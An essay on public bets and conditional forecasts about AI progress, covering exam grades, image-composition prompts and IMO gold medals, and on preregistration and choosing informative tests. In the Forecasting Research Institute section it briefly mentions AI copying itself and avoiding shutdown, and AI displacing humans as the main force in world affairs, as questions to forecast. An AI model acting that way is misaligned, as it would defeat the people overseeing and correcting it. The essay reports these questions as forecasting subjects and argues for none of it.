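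By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, and the AI may take each exam only once. Caplan marks the answers as if a student had written them, and Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five exams. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an earlier one. Barnett paid his $500 at the start.

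OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and it scored 73 out of 100 on the exam ChatGPT had nearly failed. That was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan says he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He wondered whether the model had read his blog post about the first attempt, which included the exam, but friends who knew the field assured him it had not.

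He then ruled out that explanation by giving GPT-4 the midterm from a new course, for which no earlier exams existed. It scored 74 out of 90, the best mark in the class. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "This is the real deal," and compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds.

The likely loser changed his mind within months. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote after the first A. He did not concede, because the terms give him until 2029 and he still saw a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck. That is a large drop, since accepting an even-money bet makes sense only for someone who thinks he will probably win.

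The marking is still open to argument, since Caplan grades the exams. On a question about universal basic income, he deducted points because GPT-4 had not said that the real purpose of an experiment would be to persuade believers that the policy is misguided. One reader complained that he was penalising GPT-4 for not sharing his politics. The deduction made no difference to the grade, and Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, marked the first exam separately and also gave GPT-4 an A.

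The terms also don't specify what an A would show. One of Caplan's readers objected from the start that an AI's exam results are weak evidence of whether it can do a job. Caplan can accept the As and still expect little from AI in the near future. In a separate bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, he argues that AI will take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out the terms, under which Karnofsky can win $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically by the end of 2044. The test is whether such a change is plausible "according to Bryan Caplan", so Caplan is also the judge.

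Barnett has lost a bet on AI too. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu bet against people who expected very rapid progress, using a list of milestones that the pair thought AI would not reach in time. On the market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the two, apparently Barnett, gives two reasons for the loss. He had underestimated how fast AI would progress, and he had not noticed that existing trends would carry AI past the milestones unless they slowed down a lot. The second mistake was about the bet itself, and he could have caught it before offering the bet by extending the trends on a chart.

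### Five pictures

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was trying to design stained glass with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. It could draw all the objects he asked for but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting the lipstick on the astronaut when he asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this soon. A commenter called Vitor replied that the problem was fundamental, because the systems had no internal model of the world, and he offered to bet.

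They agreed on five prompts. One asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder, and another for a child on a llama that has a bell on its tail. The best model available on 1 June 2025 would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would judge any dispute. Alexander tells the story in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), and these were the scores along the way:

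| | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to outside graders |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to outside graders |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 according to Alexander, and Gwern agreed he had won |

After three months Alexander published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, and his readers protested. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff grade the pictures, and they passed only the cat in a top hat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the farmer didn't look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim to have won and waited.

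Alexander probably believed what he wrote in September. He wanted the pictures to be right, and "a bell on its tail" was vague enough that someone hoping to see a bell could see one. Because the terms were written down, other people could say he was wrong, and an outside grader made it hard for him to argue. But even disinterested people disagreed over details. The post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* scored that model at four out of five, while Alexander, who by then had reason to be careful, gave similar pictures three.

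Forecasters also found the grading hard to predict. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), the crowd gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023, but Chen found that DALL-E 3 fell one prompt short.

By June 2025, GPT-4o had drawn all five scenes correctly on its first try, and the only doubt was whether a basketball was red or orange. Vitor conceded, but he complained that Alexander had slightly adjusted the terms, claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologised for it and then claimed victory again, all without consulting him. In *Open Thread 390* (2025), Alexander agrees that this was bad behaviour and apologises. He does not report whether Vitor now thinks image models understand what they draw.

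Gary Marcus, who was not part of the bet, accepts in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander won on the terms, but denies that the win shows AI has mastered combining parts into wholes, as Alexander had said it would. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander answered that the model does just as well on new prompts of the same difficulty, which addresses the worry about training data. Alexander had already reported a failure himself, on a longer prompt about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven.

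Alexander and Vitor hardly disagree about what GPT-4o can do. It draws scenes with three or four elements correctly and makes mistakes in more complicated ones. They disagree about whether to call that mastery, and the bet could not decide this because they had replaced the word "master" with five prompts. The bet also set a low bar. Although GPT-4o did far better, a model that got each prompt right in only one picture out of ten would have had a 65% chance of getting at least one right picture in ten attempts. That gives a 77% chance of passing three or more of the five prompts, which was enough to win the $100.

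### One bit of evidence

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives their final probabilities, 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky. They bet no money and staked only their reputations as forecasters, much as Tetlock's experts had.

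Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so neither could be proved simply right or wrong. But a gold medal was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. Statisticians measure evidence in *bits*, where each bit doubles the odds:

log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky if an AI wins gold

log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) = 0.13 bits for Christiano if none does

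An observer who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would favor Yudkowsky's view by 2 to 1 if an AI won a gold medal, and Christiano's by 1.1 to 1 if none did. Christiano first recommended this update, then moved it to a footnote when a reader objected. Neither man had thought about the question for more than a few hours, so the result would partly reflect whose quick guess was luckier. An observer would need seven 2-to-1 results in a row for the same man, on largely unrelated questions, to go from even odds to 100 to 1.

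Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit for a win, and invited him to raise his 16% if so. A higher forecast would have gained him more credit if it came true and lost him more if it did not. Yudkowsky kept the number at 16%, so nobody could later claim, as people often do in hindsight, that he had been sure of a gold medal all along.

Christiano also said that a gold medal would raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, from 25% to about 40%. A silver or bronze would not change it. He did not say how he would respond to four years without a gold medal, but to be consistent with the averaging rule, he would have had to lower the 25% to about 23.7%.

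In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores on the International Math Olympiad. Only Google had entered officially, and the organisers certified its result but not OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Before the contest, Christiano had already said he would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible, in a comment under the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The system had to exist before the contest, spend no more than 4.5 hours on each day's problems and submit one proof per problem. A company could not run a hundred attempts and report the best. When the results came in, he confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won.

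The comment also shows that two careful people had left the deadline unclear. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by the end of 2025", while Christiano meant a system that existed before that summer's contest. If an AI had first solved the problems in October, each could have claimed to be right. Christiano said that in such a case they hadn't been predicting the same event, and thought he would have given the end-of-2025 version 10%.

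Christiano also predicted that an AI had less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of those years. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless problem 6 was in algebra and problem 3 was in combinatorics, in which case it was problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, so problem 3 counted as the hardest. Google's AlphaProof did not solve it, though it did solve problem 6, which only five of the human contestants managed. In 2025 problem 6 counted as the hardest, and neither company's system solved it. Christiano was right about the hardest problem in both years, but without the written rule he would have had a long argument about whether AlphaProof had solved it in 2024.

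It is harder to find out whether he moved from 25% to 40%. In what appears to be his own 2023 comment under *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, he expects that a gold medal that year would mean transformative AI well before 2030. Another reader reminded him of the 40% and asked what had changed. Part of the answer must be that a medal in 2023 would have been more surprising than one in 2025, and that GPT-4 had appeared in the meantime. By July 2025 he was no longer starting from the 25% he had written down, so he could not use the plan to work out his new probability. After the contest, a reader asked him whether he had updated, and he apparently did not reply.

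Public commitments can make people revise their forecasts too little, as Christiano noticed in himself. He first guessed that a gold medal by 2025 was out of reach. After looking at past problems, he raised his estimate a good deal within a week, but he thinks his final figure was still too low because he wanted to stay consistent with what he had already said.

### What would change the other side's mind

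In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute collected conditional forecasts like Christiano's 40% from 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were not. The worried group were specialists in the subject, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The project, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

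They spent eight weeks on it, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. They read, argued and held video calls until each group could summarise the other's case well. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments had not caused even these changes.

The participants' main task was to look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about the longer term. One of the best was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar body, would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' conditional forecasts implied that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between the groups (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair).

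Even a good question can do only so much to bring the groups together. The institute points out that if a question existed that would do so, they would already disagree less. For example, suppose a sceptic gives H, the claim that the system has human-level scientific ability, a credence of 0.10, and an enthusiast gives it 0.60. They agree that the system would pass the relativity test with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false.

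| | Sceptic | Enthusiast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| After a pass | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After a failure | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

A pass makes both the sceptic and the enthusiast much more confident and leaves the gap between them unchanged. On average, the test closes about 25% of the gap if the sceptic's probability of a pass is right, and 18% if the enthusiast's is. Real opponents usually disagree about the likelihood ratio too. If the sceptic thinks any system could pass by copying, a pass will widen the gap.

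The institute's participants were forecasting a catastrophe, so the 5% does not carry over to arguments about how capable AI is. In a finding more relevant to those arguments, the two groups gave almost the same probability, 90% and 88%, that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. The groups agreed on a capability prediction but disagreed about one of its consequences, which fits the finding that progress in most AI abilities was a weak crux.

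### Choosing a question worth asking

In a second project, described in *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find better questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. The researchers asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimate of the risk. The 10% minimum excludes tests that would be decisive but that nobody expects a machine to pass. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact terms. Eight superforecasters then gave a probability for each event and estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, both if the event happened and if it did not.

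From these answers the researchers calculated each question's *value of information*. This is how far a person expects the answer to move their view, taking account of how likely each answer is. They express it as a percentage of the maximum, which is what the person would gain if an oracle simply told them the truth. One simple way to calculate such a figure uses squared changes. If p is the credence today, and the credence will be a after a pass and b after a failure, then

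value = P(pass) × (a − p)² + P(fail) × (b − p)²

An oracle would move the credence all the way to 1 or 0, which has a value of p × (1 − p). For the reader of the relativity test, who starts at 0.30, the maximum is 0.21. The test itself has a value of 0.25 × 0.42² + 0.75 × 0.14², or 0.059, which is 28% of the maximum. Two other invented tests show what lowers the figure:

| | Chance of a pass | After a pass | After a failure | Share of the maximum |
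|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity test | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 28% |
| A nearly impossible feat | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.293 | 2.3% |
| A task most systems can do | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.9% |

People who say what would convince them that a machine is intelligent often name something like the nearly impossible feat. A pass would leave them almost certain, but they expect a failure and would learn almost nothing from it. The relativity test is worth about twelve times as much to this reader, although a pass would be less conclusive.

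The institute compared 13 questions from the interviews with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The best interview question scored 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. The question of whether a machine will pass the demanding version of the Turing test in Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor's long-standing bet scored only 0.27%.

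The superforecasters were asked about extinction, so that last score doesn't show how good the Turing test is as evidence of intelligence. A person could think that a pass would show a great deal about a machine's abilities but hardly anything about whether it will kill everyone. The method would work equally well for beliefs about capability if the final claim were changed to one about capability that people can eventually check, such as "by 2032 an AI will be able to run a physics laboratory without help". "AI will be intelligent" would not work, because nobody could say when to score it.

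The scores also depend on what eight people said they would believe. They may have misjudged their own reactions, as people did in the experiments, and a question can look very informative only because forecasters exaggerate how much its answer would change their views. No one can check this until the results arrive, and most of the collaboration's questions resolve in 2030. The institute does not appear to have published any comparison of participants' predicted beliefs with the beliefs they held after a result. It has asked whether the side with better forecasts for 2030 should also be trusted more about 2100. Its earlier tournament gives little reason to think so, since accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to people's views of long-term risk.

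### Writing the analysis first

Scientists adopted preregistration because a researcher who can choose an analysis after seeing the data can nearly always find something that looks like an effect. Suppose a drug does nothing and a researcher measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance of at least one apparent success is 64%. To preregister a study, researchers specify in advance the main outcome, the number of participants, the rules for leaving people out and the statistical test, and a public registry records the date. In a stricter version, the *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

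Published results have changed greatly. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-treatment trials funded by an American government institute. Before 2000, when researchers began to register their trials publicly, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 96% of a sample of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports.

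Neither comparison isolates the effect of the plan. Heart patients were getting better standard care by the 2000s, so a new drug had less to improve, and psychologists may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt. Registered reports also stop journals from favoring positive results, which a plan alone doesn't do. Still, it is unlikely that 96% of psychologists' hypotheses were true.

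People also depart from their plans without saying so. Aline Claesen and colleagues compared published psychology studies with their registered plans and found many undisclosed changes. In 2023 a paper by a group of psychologists credited preregistration and other careful habits for a high rate of successful replications. The journal retracted it the next year, partly because the group had wrongly stated that they had preregistered the paper's central analysis.

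The nearest thing to a preregistered interpretation in AI comes from Epoch AI, which published its views on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad before the contest. *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* calls medals "a fickle metric". The score needed for gold depends only on how the human contestants do, so an AI can win gold because the problems happen to suit machines. The writer also said AI's proofs had so far lacked creativity, and hoped for problems that would require some.

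Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) concluded afterwards that the gold medals revealed little about progress. Five of the six problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The sixth was one of the three hardest since 2000, and no system even got the right answer. So the contest had no problem at the level of difficulty that would have revealed a new ability. Epoch had said beforehand that a medal could mislead in this way. If it had first made this argument after the medals, the argument would have looked like an excuse.

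Epoch's conclusion covers only what the medals added to what people already knew in July 2025. Christiano had set his 8% in early 2022, when no language model could do anything similar. Most of the evidence that should have changed his forecast had arrived by the spring of 2025, and the contest confirmed it. The contest was a weak test because its problems gave the models little chance to show anything new, so it was not safe to conclude from it that the models were weak.

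Several psychologists object to relying too much on plans. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that preregistration does not improve a bad theory. If a theory is too vague to imply a particular prediction, writing one down does not make the theory imply it. Daniel Lakens, who favours preregistration, argued in 2024 that researchers should sometimes depart from a plan because following it would make the test less valid, for example when an assumption behind the planned analysis turns out to be false. In his view, they should then report and explain the change.

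In the relativity test, a reader who had registered 0.92 for a pass without a leak would be right to drop to 0.67 after learning that the system had searched blindly through millions of equations. But the reader should publish both figures and the reason for the change, so that others can judge whether the blind search justifies a fall of 25 points and ask whether the reader would have checked the records after a failure.

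### Keeping a promise about the wrong test

Any dated public statement protects against forgetting, as long as someone quotes it later. Fischhoff and Beyth's students misremembered their own forecasts within months, but Christiano's readers could quote his 40% back to him years later. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study had no reminder of their earlier answers, and neither do most people who make remarks about AI in casual conversation.

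Exact terms and an outside judge protect against redefining success, as Alexander did for a few days in September 2022. Money seems to matter less than the judge, since Christiano and Yudkowsky staked none and still settled their bet without a quarrel. None of the three bets specified what success would mean, so none prevented an argument about it. A conditional forecast does specify this, by stating the belief that should follow from a result. But it is only as good as the person's ability to predict their own reaction, and Lilley and Wheaton found that people who had made such a forecast mostly kept to it only on the question they had answered.

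No method of commitment can make up for a badly chosen test. Suppose Douglas Hofstadter had turned his 1979 speculation into a registered plan, with a judge and a deadline, and promised to credit any program that beat everyone at chess with general intelligence. Keeping that promise would have required him to announce in 1997 that Deep Blue was generally intelligent. He would have been right to break it, because the announcement would have been false.

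A person can reduce this risk by stating in advance what else should be true if the test means what they think it does. Hofstadter's reasoning implied that a champion chess program would also be able to talk about poetry, which anyone could have checked. Marcus has made a prediction of this kind about AI-generated pictures. He expects failures like the three-headed bear to still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models, and he has offered Alexander a new bet. To make it a better test than the last one, they would need to define "easy", perhaps as five failures in an hour's work, and have someone else write the prompts after the developers have finished the model.
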